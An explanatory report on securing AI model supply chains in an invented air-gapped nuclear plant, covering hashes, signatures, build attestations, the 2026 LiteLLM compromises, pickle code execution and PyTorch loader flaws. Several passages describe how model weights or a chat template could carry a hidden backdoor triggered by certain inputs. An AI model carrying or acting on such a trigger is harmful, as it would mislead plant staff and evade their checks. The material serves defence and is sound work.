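# Trust boundaries in installing, updating and patching AI systems in air-gapped facilities

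## What a trust boundary is, and why an air-gapped AI system has several

An air-gapped facility is a site whose protected computers have no physical connection to any outside network. Nuclear plants, military networks and some industrial control systems use air gaps because an attacker on the internet has no path to a machine without a cable or radio link to the outside. These computers cannot download updates, so someone has to carry in new software by hand when the old version becomes outdated.

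AI systems add to that burden. A language model that answers maintenance questions, or a program that learns to spot failing sensors, consists of files, and few facilities could make them all. A company or laboratory elsewhere trained the model, many separate projects produced the software that runs it, and both keep needing corrections after installation. With each delivery, the facility accepts files it did not make and can only partly check.

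A trust boundary is a point where data or code passes from a less trusted party or system to a more trusted one, so somebody must check it there. A crossing is one occasion when files or data pass a trust boundary. The air gap is only one of an AI system's trust boundaries. Others lie wholly outside or wholly inside the gap, so it is a mistake to treat everything behind the gap as safe.

### How threat modelling draws the line

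The term "trust boundary" comes from threat modelling, the practice of working out on paper how someone could attack a system, preferably before anyone builds it. Microsoft's *Evaluate application threats with threat modeling*, a training page for security architects, describes the usual method. The analyst draws a data flow diagram showing the people and systems outside, the processes that transform or route data, the stores that hold it, and the flows between them. The analyst then marks every place where the level of trust changes. Any flow that crosses a mark needs authentication, authorisation and validation.

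Microsoft's requirements are meant for web services, but they also apply to a file on a disk. Authentication establishes who produced the file. Authorisation determines whether that party may supply this kind of file to this system. Validation checks whether the contents are acceptable, whoever sent them.

A trust boundary can lie inside an organisation as well as at its edge. The examples in Microsoft's *Trust boundary* include firewalls, connections to outside services, and the parts of a system that only administrators can use. The term is fairly recent. In the Shostack + Friends Blog's *Why do we call them trust boundaries?*, Adam Shostack, who teaches threat modelling, found it properly defined in the 2003 edition of a Microsoft programming manual but absent from the 2002 edition.

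Shostack also discusses the rival term "security boundary", which at Microsoft has come to mean a trust boundary that the company has defended well for a long time. He dislikes the idea that a boundary exists only once somebody commits to defending it. His view is more useful to anyone who runs a facility, because the change in trust exists whether or not anyone guards it. For example, a plant that feeds unchecked sensor records into a model has an undefended trust boundary where the records enter.

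### What counts as an air gap

An air gap, in the strict sense, is the absence of any physical connection to outside networks, so every transfer is a deliberate manual act. *Trust Mechanisms for Offline Generative AI at the Edge* (Feretzakis and Papaspyridis, 2026) uses the term this way and proposes a scale of five "connectivity regimes" for AI systems, which is not an established standard. A C0 system has a permanent broadband link to a cloud service. A C1 system may have the same link but runs its model on local machines and uses the cloud as a fallback. A C2 system works offline and synchronises from time to time. A C3 system has no routine two-way connection and receives updates through controlled channels, including one-way links. A C4 system, the only one that is air-gapped, has no physical connection, and files enter only through controlled manual procedures.

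Vendors use the term "air gap" more freely. *What is Air Gap Security?*, an explainer from the security company Huntress, also applies it to networks whose firewalls regulate a connection that stays up, and to networks behind a data diode, a device that lets data flow in one direction only. A mistaken firewall rule or an intruder with administrator rights can open the connection without anyone touching a cable. A data diode has no such rule to get wrong, but one that points inwards will pass harmful files along with good ones, and nobody has to handle either. An air gap in the strict sense requires someone to handle each transfer, which gives the facility a chance to check it but also makes the person carrying the disk part of the route.

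### Which routes of attack survive

Eggers and Sample (2020), in *Vulnerabilities in Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning Applications and Data*, a report from the US government's Idaho National Laboratory, name five routes by which attackers reach digital systems in nuclear facilities:

- wired connections
- wireless connections
- portable media, such as USB drives and maintenance laptops
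- insiders
- the supply chain

They consider AI systems potentially open to all five routes. A strict air gap closes the wired and wireless routes, provided no device has a radio left on. The other three stay open. Staff still connect portable media when they change settings or install updates. Employees and contractors still have access and can do harm deliberately or by accident. An attacker may also corrupt a product at any stage of its supply, before it reaches the facility.

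An attack on AI software can easily combine all three routes. Someone alters a library at its source, and an honest technician copies it to a disk and carries the disk inside, so no step needs a network. *Computer Security Techniques for Nuclear Facilities* (2021), guidance from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), calls such a technician an unwitting insider. The IAEA adds in a footnote that an isolated part of a plant still occasionally depends on information from outside, such as updates by CD-ROM or USB, and that each transfer gives an attacker an opportunity.

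How much risk updates pose to an air-gapped system is not fully settled. *Cyber Attack and Defense Use Cases for Autonomous and Remote Operations* (Spirito, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), a threat assessment by Idaho National Laboratory and three universities, considers a hypothetical small reactor on a military base with an isolated system of monitoring sensors. It says scheduled updates are "highly unlikely" to introduce vulnerabilities. A paragraph later, however, it explains that the air gap does not hinder an attacker who works through tainted libraries, because the harmful code can be written to run at a set time and needs no contact with its maker once inside.

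The first judgement seems too optimistic. Once a system is running, the scheduled update is the obvious way for a tainted library to get in. The same assessment does list vendors' periodic updates among the ways to poison a model when it discusses machine-learning models.

Spirito and colleagues list targets for attacks on reactor AI but do not map trust boundaries. For one design, they add four points of attack: the hardware, the software environment, the models and the interfaces. The targets for an imagined plant-management system include the sensor database, the supplier's engineers and programming tools, and the supplier's quarterly update. Many of these are outside the plant. An appendix urges defenders to reason in graphs, as attackers do: "Stop thinking in lists!" A data flow diagram is one such graph. Drawing the quarterly delivery as an arrow and marking where trust changes along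 it would begin to turn the list of targets into a data flow diagram.

### An invented plant

The example plant is a nuclear power station invented for illustration. Its internal network is air-gapped in the strict sense. Staff gather and inspect files before transfer in a staging area, a connected but separate system outside the gap. The plant runs two AI systems inside the gap.

The first is a maintenance assistant. Technicians type questions about pumps, valves and procedures, and it answers from the plant's own documents. It is built on an open-weight model, which means the publisher lets others download the weights, the learned numbers that determine how the model behaves. This model has 70 billion weights, also called parameters, and at 16 bits (two bytes) each, their files take up 140 gigabytes. Nobody can check 70 billion numbers the way a reviewer reads a program's source code line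 by line, and Feretzakis and Papaspyridis note that parameters resist human review and have diffuse effects on behaviour. The weights could contain a backdoor, behaviour that appears only when a particular input is present, without any visible sign of it.

The model's answers also depend on an adapter and a document collection. The adapter, supplied by a contractor, is a small file of extra weights that changes how this particular model behaves, in this case to suit the plant's vocabulary. The collection holds the plant's manuals, procedures and past work orders. When someone asks a question, software searches the collection for similar passages and gives them to the model with the question. Anyone who can write to the collection can therefore change an answer without changing any weights.

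A model's weights need software to load them and answer requests. This software is called the serving stack, and it includes libraries, drivers for the graphics processors, and a container image, which packages a program with most of what it needs to run. The serving stack is ordinary code that runs with whatever rights the administrators give it, and it handles every question and every retrieved document.

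The second system is a sensor-fault detector, which the plant trains on its own data. It learns from records of normal running how the readings hang together, predicts what each sensor ought to show, and raises an alarm when the difference between the real value x and the predicted value x̂ exceeds a threshold τ:

|x − x̂| > τ

The detector warns the operators but controls nothing. What it flags depends heavily on the records it is trained on. Spirito and colleagues describe a technique in which engineers deliberately put data from one known fault among the normal data, so that the model stops flagging that fault and they can tell it from another. Engineers sometimes do this on purpose, but a planted or carelessly labelled record could also stop the model from flagging a fault without their knowing.

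### Hashes and signatures

Most checks at a trust boundary start with a hash, a short fingerprint that software computes from a file. The common SHA-256 method turns any file, whether a one-page procedure or 140 gigabytes of weights, into 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. If one bit of the file changes, the hash changes too. The example plant can compute the model's hash in the staging area and again inside, and if the two match, conclude that the copy is exact. But a match doesn't show that the first copy was the right one, because an attacker who controls the download site can replace both the file and its published hash.

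A signature partly solves this problem. It is a cryptographic proof that the holder of a given key approved a given file. The publisher computes the file's hash and signs it with a secret key, and anyone who has the matching public key can check the result offline. The plant then has to trust one key instead of each file, so it must obtain the public key by a route it has reason to trust. If the publisher loses control of the secret key, somebody must carry that news inside as well, because no machine behind an air gap receives it automatically.

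In Microsoft's terms, a valid signature provides authentication and the plant's list of approved suppliers provides authorisation, but validation is still needed. Feretzakis and Papaspyridis divide the problem more finely for what they call knowledge packs, which are signed bundles of documents with their search index. A signature over a list of hashes shows that the bytes come from an authorised publisher and have not changed since signing. It does not show that the release is current, because an old version with known flaws keeps its valid signature. It also does not show that the contents are true or harmless, because a publisher can sign a poisoned document or a backdoored model in good faith. When they built a poisoned pack and signed it validly, it passed every check they ran on it.

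### Levels and zones inside the gap

The IAEA guidance describes a way nuclear operators already have to draw boundaries inside a plant. A security level expresses how much protection a function needs, in proportion to the worst that could happen if someone compromised it. A security zone is a group of systems that share a level and common requirements. The IAEA's example has five levels, from level 1, which has the strictest rules and covers systems such as reactor protection, to level 5, which has the loosest. The agency says each facility should adapt this example, and the guidance does not bind states.

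At the strictest levels, network traffic runs outwards only. No network traffic may enter level 1 from a less protected level, with rare exceptions that some states forbid altogether. Level 2 sends data to level 3 and accepts little more than acknowledgements in return. The direction reverses where a zone exists only to manage sensitive information, which may enter the restricted network but may not leave it. What counts as "more trusted" depends on whether the operator is protecting the correctness of a system or the secrecy of its data. The example plant has to protect both, because a bad update does damage if it gets in and plant records could do damage if they get out.

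Software updates move from the least protected place to the most protected, which is the opposite of the direction the one-way rules allow for network traffic. People therefore bring updates in on portable media, so the IAEA's example for level 1 requires case-by-case approval and verification before anyone connects external storage.

Eggers and Sample found in 2020 that national guidance on nuclear cyber security generally had nothing specific to AI. But the IAEA's method assigns levels by function, so it can still be applied to the plant's two AI systems. The maintenance assistant does the work of document and work-order systems, which the example puts at level 4. The fault detector resembles the process supervision systems at level 3.

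If both systems share one server with graphics processors, the stricter level applies to the whole zone, so every manual added to the assistant's collection must meet level 3 rules. Separate servers cost more but let each system follow the rules for its own level.

The IAEA's example bars internet access at levels 3 and 4 but allows controlled remote maintenance. A strict air gap rules out remote maintenance too, so the vendor's engineers cannot log in to repair the assistant, and every repair arrives as a file.

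The detector's training data crosses a trust boundary that isn't visible in the plant. The sensor readings come from control systems at level 2, which are better protected than the detector. The notes recording when a pump was healthy or failing come from work orders at level 4. These notes move up one level of protection when they enter the detector, though a technician may have typed them at the end of a shift without expecting a model to learn from them.

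### Six activities

The table sets out the boundaries of the example plant in the order in which its staff meet them.

| Activity | What crosses | Direction | Who vouches for it | Power it gains inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obtaining | Weights, adapter, serving stack | From publishers and the contractor to the staging area | The publishers and the contractor, by hash and signature where they provide them | None yet, though harmful code could already run in the staging area |
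| Transferring | The same files, and the medium that carries them | From the staging area across the air gap | The staff who inspected the files and carried the medium | Contact with a machine on the internal network |
| Installing | Serving stack, weights, settings | From internal storage to the working servers | The plant's administrators, who rely on the earlier checks | The stack runs as code and handles all questions and documents |
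| Updating | New weights, adapters and documents | From outside, or from the plant's own authors, into the running assistant | The publisher, the contractor, or the owner of each document | Changes answers while the program stays the same |
| Patching | Replacement libraries and drivers | From software maintainers outside to the working servers | The maintainers, many of them unknown to the plant | The same rights as the code it replaces, sometimes full control of the machine |
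| Collecting training data | Sensor records and technicians' notes | From plant systems into the detector's training set; outwards too if a contractor does the training | Usually nobody by signature; calibration records and the technician's word | Shapes what the detector treats as normal |

The first three rows cover largely the same files, but a different party vouches for them in each. By installation, the administrators are relying on the staff who carried the disk, and those staff relied on a publisher's signature. An error at the start carries through to later steps unless someone repeats the check.

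The control an item has over a computer also doesn't reliably indicate how much physical harm it can cause. Unlike a driver that runs with full control of a server, a document in the assistant's collection can't execute anything, but if it gives the wrong pressure for a valve test, it could lead to the injury of the person doing the test.

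## Obtaining models and libraries

Before anything crosses the air gap, the plant's staff must gather it in the staging area. They choose a source for each item, fix an exact version, find all its dependencies, download everything, compare hashes, verify signatures and write a bill of materials, which lists every component with its version and hash. They choose the source first because a later hash check can't correct a bad choice.

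### Choosing a source

For the maintenance assistant, the plant could use open weights, buy a model from a vendor or train one itself.

Many people hold copies of a popular open-weight model, so the plant can compare the hash of its copy with theirs. If an attacker gave an altered version only to the plant, its hash would differ from everyone else's. Outside researchers can also test the same files the plant will run. The plant still has to trust the publisher's data, machines and staff, and trust that the account it downloads from belongs to the publisher.

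A vendor can hand over its public key in person and answer for faults under a contract. But few outsiders will have examined the delivered file, and if the vendor tuned it for this plant alone, there is no other customer to compare hashes with. The vendor may also have started from someone else's open weights, in which case the plant trusts that publisher too, perhaps without knowing its name. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) notes that providers have commercial and legal reasons to keep a model's ancestry opaque. A buyer can at least use the contract to require the vendor to disclose the base model.

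A plant that trains a model in-house does not have to trust an outside publisher. This is not feasible for a model with 70 billion parameters, and a plant that only fine-tunes such a model inherits whatever the base model contains. A plant would normally train the small fault detector in-house. It then has to trust its own records and staff, as well as the training software, which still comes from outside. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025), a review from Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, describes mistakes in the release process of TensorFlow, a major training framework, that would have let an attacker publish malicious versions of it.

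The plant can check the assistant's model most thoroughly if it is a widely used open-weight model obtained from the publisher's own account. The adapter has to come from the contractor, so the plant still has to trust at least one vendor.

### Lookalike names

In late 2022 someone uploaded a package called torchtriton to PyPI, the public index from which most Python programmers install libraries. PyTorch, another major framework, already had a component of that name on its own index. Smith and Ingram explain that pip, the standard installer, preferred the public copy when users had it search both indexes. These users got the malicious package even though they had typed the right name, and it collected user names, environment variables and files from their home directories and sent them out.

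Other impostor packages depend on a user's mistake. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) says that most malware on the index arrives as new packages, many with names that imitate real ones, and that people create about 700 to 800 new projects there every day.

Model names can be abused in the same way. A model hub, a site that hosts models for download, identifies each model by an account and a title, and a stranger can upload something under a familiar title. Honest copies can also be mistaken for the original. Many users publish quantised versions, which store each weight in fewer bits to save memory. Cesarano and Monperrus note that people often refer to these by the original model's name, although their weights differ. A lookalike's file may also contain hidden code, so the plant has to check for it before letting the file in.

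Staff should copy names from the publisher's own documentation and record the publisher's account as well as the title. They should also set their installers to search only a single index that they fill with approved packages, so that a stranger's package on the public index can't be installed in place of the real one.

### Exact versions and indirect dependencies

A Python package usually specifies its dependencies loosely, for example as version 2 or later of another library. The installer's resolver works through these requirements, and those of each library it adds, until it has chosen one version of each. Unless someone has pinned the versions, the same command can install different code from one day to the next.

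To fix package versions, staff run the resolver once and save the result as a lock file, which records the exact version and hash of every package. PyPI warns that the command pip freeze doesn't produce a lock file, because it records versions without hashes. PyPI also advises against relying on tags, the version labels that projects attach to their source code, because a project can move a tag to different code. The resolver has to run for the same operating system and Python version as the servers inside the gap, because a package may have a separate file for each, with its own hash.

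Cesarano and Monperrus measured how much a full AI system brings in this way. They listed the jobs such a system involves, from collecting data to serving answers, and had a large language model suggest open-source projects for each. They kept a project only if a primary source, such as an AI laboratory's engineering blog, documented its use in production. This left 48 projects, with at least one for every job. They used each language's package manager to find the projects' dependencies, and counted lines of code, excluding comments, blank lines and generated files.

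The 48 projects declare 4,664 direct dependencies and resolve to 11,508 packages. The projects contain 82.6 million lines of code, and the packages they pull in add another 309 million, nearly four times as many.

The example plant would not need all 48 projects, because the set includes tools for data collection and large-scale training that a maintenance assistant does not use. But the count includes only direct dependencies for C and C++, and it omits graphics drivers that a program loads when it runs. The plant has to resolve the dependencies of its own stack to get its own count. If that count were a tenth of the KTH total, and a reviewer spent half an hour on each package, the review would take more than 14 working weeks, and many of the packages would have new versions by the end.

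Nobody will read all this code, so the plant gains most by needing less of it. An air-gapped assistant can't call cloud services, so it can drop every library that exists for that purpose. In May 2026 attackers published a malicious version of mistralai, a library for calling models from the French company Mistral. The LiteLLM project, whose software connects programs to models from many suppliers, including Mistral, reported that it was unaffected because its software sends requests directly and never installs that library.

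Staff should install the remaining packages on a test machine with no network connection, so that they can find anything missing before the transfer and avoid a second crossing. Practitioners have begun to build software in a similar way, cutting off network access once the dependencies are in place. Rahman, Acar and colleagues (2026) report in *S3C2 Summit 2025-09* on a meeting of ten practitioners from eight companies, who considered this more reliable than judging packages by reputation scores.

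### The LiteLLM compromise of March 2026

On 24 March 2026, attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM to PyPI. Dholakia and Jaff, LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, explain in *Security Townhall Updates* (2026) that the attackers got in through Trivy, a security scanner that the project's release process ran without pinning it to a specific version. A compromised copy of Trivy ran in the shared environment where LiteLLM kept long-lived publishing credentials, which let the attackers upload to PyPI directly.

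LiteLLM version 1.82.7 appeared at 10:39 UTC and version 1.82.8 at 10:52. FutureSearch, which first reported the attack, explains in *litellm 1.82.8 Supply Chain Attack on PyPI (March 2026)* (2026) that the second version collected SSH keys, cloud credentials, database passwords, Kubernetes secrets and command histories, encrypted them, and sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. This code ran whenever Python started, even if no program used LiteLLM.

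FutureSearch had not requested the new version. Its published transcript (FutureSearch, 2026) shows that another tool pulled it in as an indirect dependency six minutes after the upload. A bug then made the malware start copies of itself until the machine crashed, and an engineer investigated.

Accounts differ on how long the bad versions were available. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives about 40 minutes, and FutureSearch's *Have you been pwned?* (2026) gives 46. PyPI gives 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, with more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI's figure is the most credible, because PyPI imposed the quarantine and the shorter times don't fit its download count. PyPI estimates that people normally install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute. To reach 119,000 downloads in 46 minutes, the two bad versions alone would have needed about 2,600 a minute.

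Users who had pinned their version of LiteLLM were not affected, and LiteLLM says its official container image was safe for this reason. FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* counted 2,337 packages on PyPI that depend on LiteLLM, and 88 per cent of them allowed the malicious versions. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reports that in August the security firm Hudson Rock analysed a 153-gigabyte archive of data stolen in the attack and linked it to 2,488 corporate domains.

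In the example plant, the damage would have depended on where the package ran. Behind the air gap, the malware could have read the same secrets but could not have sent them out, though the bug could still have crashed the server. In the staging area, the malware could have sent them out. The plant should therefore keep nothing in the staging area that an attacker could use later, least of all the keys staff use to approve files for entry.

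### How long to wait before downloading

A plant that waited until each new release was a day old before downloading it would have avoided the March attack. It would also have avoided the attack on telnyx, another Python package, which PyPI took 3 hours and 42 minutes to quarantine. PyPI recommends such a waiting period and gives three days as an example. The installer uv can already enforce one, and the programmer Simon Willison reports that pip added the feature in version 26.1.

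Waiting helps only if someone finds the attack before the waiting period ends. These cases may make it look more effective than it is, because someone caught each attack within hours. In March, a programming error exposed the malware, which might otherwise have gone unnoticed for more than three days.

So far, security firms have scanned new uploads without waiting for victims, so they could raise the alarm even if everyone else delayed downloading. When attackers published another malicious LiteLLM release in October 2026, several firms spotted it within six minutes, according to TecnoAndroid's *LiteLLM compromesso* (2026). PyPI still took well over an hour to remove it, so early detection protected only those who had not yet downloaded it.

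The main drawback of waiting is that it also delays urgent fixes. LiteLLM argues that attackers can now use AI agents to work out an exploit from a public security patch before users have upgraded. It plans to release the most serious fixes to customers of a private registry first. PyPI advises making an exception for security updates, and two common update tools, Dependabot and Renovate, skip the waiting period for them by default. However, an attacker can take advantage of an automatic exception by describing a malicious release as a security fix.

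Waiting a week does less harm in an air-gapped plant than it does for most users. If a disk goes in once a month, the wait delays nothing as long as staff choose the versions a week before. An attacker who learns of a flaw in the assistant's software also still needs a way to reach it. Neither applies to the staging area, which is always connected to the internet, so its own software needs fixes quickly.

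A workable rule would be to wait a week before accepting routine releases. A named person could grant an exception for a particular version after establishing that someone could exploit the flaw it fixes where the plant runs the component. The week is a judgement, as nobody has measured the best length, but it comfortably covers the known attacks on LiteLLM and telnyx.

### Hashes by a separate route

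Once the files are in the staging area, staff compute their hashes and compare them with published values. With a lock file, the installer does this automatically, but the hashes in the lock file come from the package index at the time the lock file was created. If a package was already malicious then, it will pass every later check. The facility therefore needs at least one hash obtained through a separate channel.

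After the March attack, LiteLLM published hashes for its releases from version 1.78.0 to 1.82.6, having compared each with the project's source code. Anyone who had downloaded one of these releases from PyPI could check it against LiteLLM's website. However, the website is an independent check on PyPI only if different credentials control the two. During the attack, FutureSearch saw that someone had used the project owner's account to close the public warning about the malware as "not planned", and concluded that attackers had probably taken over the account. Anyone with that level of access could also have changed a list of hashes.

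A better second route for checking 140 gigabytes of weights might be a printed hash that the publisher sends by post, or a hash from another organisation that downloaded the same model months earlier. A match with the older copy shows that nobody has swapped the file since, but not that the original was sound.

### What signatures and build attestations prove

A model usually consists of many files, so a single signature has to cover all of them. The model-signing specification from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, does this with a signed list of hashes, one for each file, as in the knowledge packs of Feretzakis and Papaspyridis. If someone alters or removes a file, verification fails. Successful verification proves only that the key holder approved exactly this set of files.

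The model the plant wants may well be unsigned. Cesarano and Monperrus cite a 2023 study of Hugging Face, the largest model hub, which found that provenance records were often incomplete and rarely signed. The study is old, but the practitioners whom Rahman and colleagues recorded in September 2025 still discussed aligning hubs with provenance frameworks as a new idea.

Build attestations record how a file was made. In-toto is a framework for signed statements about each step of a process, recording what went in, what came out and who carried out the step. SLSA, short for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts, grades how far a user can rely on such records. Its first build level requires a record to exist, the second requires the service that ran the build to sign it, and the third also requires the service to isolate builds from one another, so that the people who start a build can't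 forge its record. A valid record proves that the build service claims to have made the file from a particular source by a particular process. It doesn't prove that the source is harmless or that nobody has taken over the service.

Practice falls well short of the SLSA framework. Many of the practitioners studied by Rahman and colleagues were unsure what its levels require of them, and they found the volume of records and the regular replacement of keys a burden.

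The October attack on LiteLLM tested these protections. After March, the project had switched to short-lived publishing credentials and started signing its container images. Dholakia wrote in *Announcing CI/CD v2 for LiteLLM* that users could "independently verify" that the images came from the project. On 21 October, the project's own release process built, signed and published a malicious version, 1.107.0.

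The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026) summarises the project's analysis of the attack. In May, someone put a master key in a public repository. The team noticed and marked it for revocation, but never revoked it. In October, an attacker used the key to reach an internal system and take an access token belonging to the owner of the project's GitHub account. The attacker then obtained the tokens of two engineers. Releases normally needed approval from an account tied to one device, but that week the team had relaxed the rule so that any two engineers could release. The attacker started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another.

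The altered process took its source code from a repository called Berri-AI/litellm, whose name differs from the real BerriAI/litellm by one hyphen. Help Net Security reports that the build records for the container image listed the fake repository. A plant that verified only the signature would have accepted the image. Also comparing the recorded source with the expected one would have led the plant to refuse it.

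Cesarano and Monperrus warned in April that a compromised build process can produce malicious files with valid signatures, and gave the March attack as their example. According to LiteLLM, the March attackers bypassed the build process, so the example was wrong, but the warning exactly describes what happened in October.

The table compares how five checks would have fared against the two attacks.

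| Check | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Lock file with versions and hashes | Stops it, unless staff made the lock during the attack | The same |
| Three-day wait | Stops it | Stops it |
| Signature on the container image | No use: LiteLLM did not yet sign images, and the attack did not affect them | Passes the malicious image |
| Source named in the build record | No use: the attackers bypassed the build process | Stops the container image, if somebody compares the name |
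| Package compared with the project's published source | Stops it: no matching release existed | Stops it: the package had extra files |

The last check, comparing the package's file list with that of its official source, deserves more use than it gets. In October, the attacker added three files to the LiteLLM package and left its application code unchanged, according to TecnoAndroid. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*, a German trade report, adds that the official source for that version was clean. The comparison takes minutes, so it suits urgent fixes that can't wait a week. It works less well for compiled code, which a reviewer can't match against its source by eye.

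### Why a hash cannot vouch for training

Reproducible builds allow a stronger test of compiled software. If the same source and tools always produce the same file, bit for bit, an independent party can rebuild the program and compare hashes, and a mismatch reveals tampering.

Cesarano and Monperrus argue that no such test exists for trained models. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order of operations matters. In 32-bit arithmetic, for example,

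(100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 = 0

because the 1 disappears in rounding, whereas

(100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 = 1

Graphics processors carry out many additions at once, and the order can vary from run to run, which slightly changes how results are rounded. These differences compound over millions of training steps, so two correct runs of the same procedure give different weights. A mismatch between a published model and a rerun is therefore not evidence of tampering.

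An attacker who controls the training machines can supply a backdoored model with a correct hash, a valid signature and an attestation that describes the intended training, and nobody can expose the difference by repeating the training. The KTH researchers argue that SLSA and in-toto only move the problem, because the plant now has to trust whoever signed the attestation.

The argument is sound for large models, but ordinary software differs from them less than it appears to. According to Rahman and colleagues, many teams want reproducible builds and few manage them consistently. So for most of its libraries, the plant has to trust whoever built them, as it does for the model, although someone could in principle rebuild the libraries but not the model.

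The argument also doesn't apply equally to every model. Training frameworks offer settings that fix the order of operations, though they slow training somewhat. With a model as small as the fault detector, the plant can use these settings, train twice on identical machines with identical software, and expect matching hashes. This would expose tampering on one of the machines, but not a bad record in the data that both used.

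The most practical remedy Cesarano and Monperrus propose is to split the work into steps and check by hash those that always give the same result, such as preparing the data or quantising the finished model. The example plant could do this now by downloading the original weights and quantising them itself, so that it need not trust someone else's conversion. Only the training step would then depend on an attestation.

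They also suggest measuring how much honest training runs vary and testing whether a model falls within that range. A model with a backdoor that appears only with its trigger might well pass such a test. Another proposal is to have the processors attest to what they ran, but the researchers say neither method yet works at the scale of the largest training runs. The plant currently has no way to confirm how the publisher trained the 70-billion-parameter assistant.

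### The bill of materials

The staff then record what they have obtained. A lock file is a good start but covers only what one package manager installed. A container image may combine several earlier images with packages from different languages, and Cesarano and Monperrus note that no single file declares everything inside. The plant should therefore draw up its bill from the finished image and add drivers and model files by hand. Each entry needs:

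- the full name, including the account or index it came from
- the exact version, and the hash of the file
- the date of download, and where the comparison hash came from
- the key that signed it, if any, and the source and build service in its attestation
- the component that required it, if nobody at the plant chose it directly

The entry for a component's parent is easy to omit from the bill of materials, but without it, nobody can tell why a package like LiteLLM is in the system or what would break if the package were removed. Staff will also need the bill to find a component that turns out to be bad.

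Models need further entries because their parts depend on each other in ways that no installer checks. An adapter works properly only with the exact base model it was trained on. The assistant's search index works only with the embedding model that built it. This second, smaller model turns passages into numbers so that software can compare them. Cesarano and Monperrus warn that if someone replaces the embedding model but keeps the old index, the system keeps running without any obvious error. Technicians would get less relevant passages.

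According to the same study, proposed formats for AI bills of materials describe each item but don't link them. The plant can link them itself by adding the base model's hash to the adapter's entry and the embedding model's hash to the index's entry. The contractor has to supply the base model's hash, because the adapter file may give only the model's name, which several versions can share.

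## Inspecting model files and weights before entry

A model with a correct hash and signature can still be dangerous, because its file may contain code that runs as soon as somebody opens it, and its weights may contain a backdoor. Staff can remove most of the danger from code by choosing the right file format. Nobody has a reliable way to inspect weights for hidden behaviour, so the plant has to combine imperfect tests with limits on what the model can do.

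### How opening a model file can run code

While a model is in use, Python holds it in memory as objects: tables of weights, settings and the links between them. Saving the model turns these objects into bytes, and loading it rebuilds the objects from the bytes. Python's own format for this is pickle, which became the usual way to exchange models.

A pickle file is a list of instructions. Python follows them one at a time and keeps its intermediate results on a stack, a pile from which it takes the top item. Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025), in *PickleBall*, describe the main steps, which for a table of weights look like this:

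1. An import instruction names a Python function, such as one that builds a table from raw numbers, and puts it on the stack.
2. Further instructions add what the function needs, such as the table's dimensions.
3. A call instruction takes all of this off the stack, runs the function and puts the result back.
4. A stop instruction hands the finished object to the program that asked for the model.

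The format doesn't restrict which function the import instruction may name, so a file can import and call a Python function that runs operating-system commands. The command runs with the rights of whoever loaded the model, before anyone has queried it. The file can still deliver a working model, so the user may notice nothing.

Safetensors, a format that Hugging Face released in 2022, stores only data. A header gives the name, number type, shape and position of each table of numbers, and the rest of the file contains the numbers. The loader reads the header and copies the numbers into memory without running any code from the file. GGUF, a common format for quantised models, also stores data without Python code.

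Kellas and colleagues found that 44.9 per cent of popular Hugging Face repositories contained pickle files in March 2025. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports them in only 9.3 per cent of 10,023 popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the earlier one includes older repositories and relies on file extensions, but they suggest that newer models use pickle less. The plant can probably get a recent language model as safetensors. It should still check for leftover pickle files, because publishers often keep the pickle version beside the safetensors one.

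Like pickle files, Keras model files can carry code. Keras, another machine-learning library, lets developers store small Python functions inside a model as "Lambda layers". Smith and Ingram explain that Keras added a safe mode to block such code, but still ran the old, vulnerable loader for files from version 2.12 or earlier. An attacker could use an old-style file to get around the protection, even on an up-to-date installation.

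### The flaw in PyTorch's safe mode

PyTorch's restricted mode for loading pickle files, weights_only=True, lets a file call only functions on an approved list. In 2025 a researcher showed that a malicious file could still run commands in this mode. *CVE-2025-32434*, an entry in the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), lists versions 2.5.1 and earlier as affected and version 2.6.0 as fixed. PyTorch's documentation had described the mode as safe, as the researcher's advisory in OSV's *PyTorch* notes, and people who had turned it on for protection were exposed.

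Another flaw in the same mode became public in January 2026. According to OSV's *CVE-2026-24747*, in PyTorch versions before 2.10.0 a crafted file could corrupt memory and might let an attacker run code. OSV's *PyTorch Vulnerable to Remote Code Execution via Untrusted Checkpoint Files* (2026) rates the flaw's severity at 8.8 out of 10.

These flaws matter more behind an air gap, where a server may run the same version of PyTorch for months. A server on version 2.9 has the fix for the 2025 flaw but not for the 2026 one. If the plant admits only safetensors files, an attacker can't use either flaw through a model, because both depend on a malicious pickle file.

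The restricted mode also blocks some harmless models. Kellas and colleagues examined 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle files, and in 219 of them (15.4 per cent) at least one model used a function outside the approved list. Some libraries therefore turn the mode off in their own loading code, so a technician using one may think the restriction is on when it isn't.

### What a data-only format leaves open

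The parser, the software that reads a safetensors file, can still have flaws. Trail of Bits' *EleutherAI Security Assessment* (2023), an audit of the safetensors library, found that the parser did not properly check the header against the size of the data. Someone could append extra data to make a file that was also valid in another format, and two programs might then read it as two different models. Staff could inspect one model while the server ran the other, and the hashes would match because the file was the same. To prevent this, staff should inspect the file with the same parser version as the server uses, and check that the header accounts for every byte.

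Most chat models come with a chat template, a short program in a templating language that arranges the system's instructions, the user's question and any retrieved documents in the layout the model learned in training. The serving stack runs the template for every request. If the stack doesn't restrict what a template can call, a malicious one could run code on the server. Even a restricted template could add a hidden instruction whenever a question mentions a certain pump, making the assistant behave as if it had a backdoor although its weights were sound. A template is usually short enough for a person to read in full, so the plant should approve one copy and make the server use it.

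Some models use designs that the standard libraries don't support, so their publishers supply Python files to run them. In Hugging Face's Transformers library, this code runs only if the user turns on the trust_remote_code option. The facility should leave that option off and choose a model that the library already supports. If no supported model is suitable, someone has to review the supplied code as they would any other program and approve that exact version.

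### What model scanners catch

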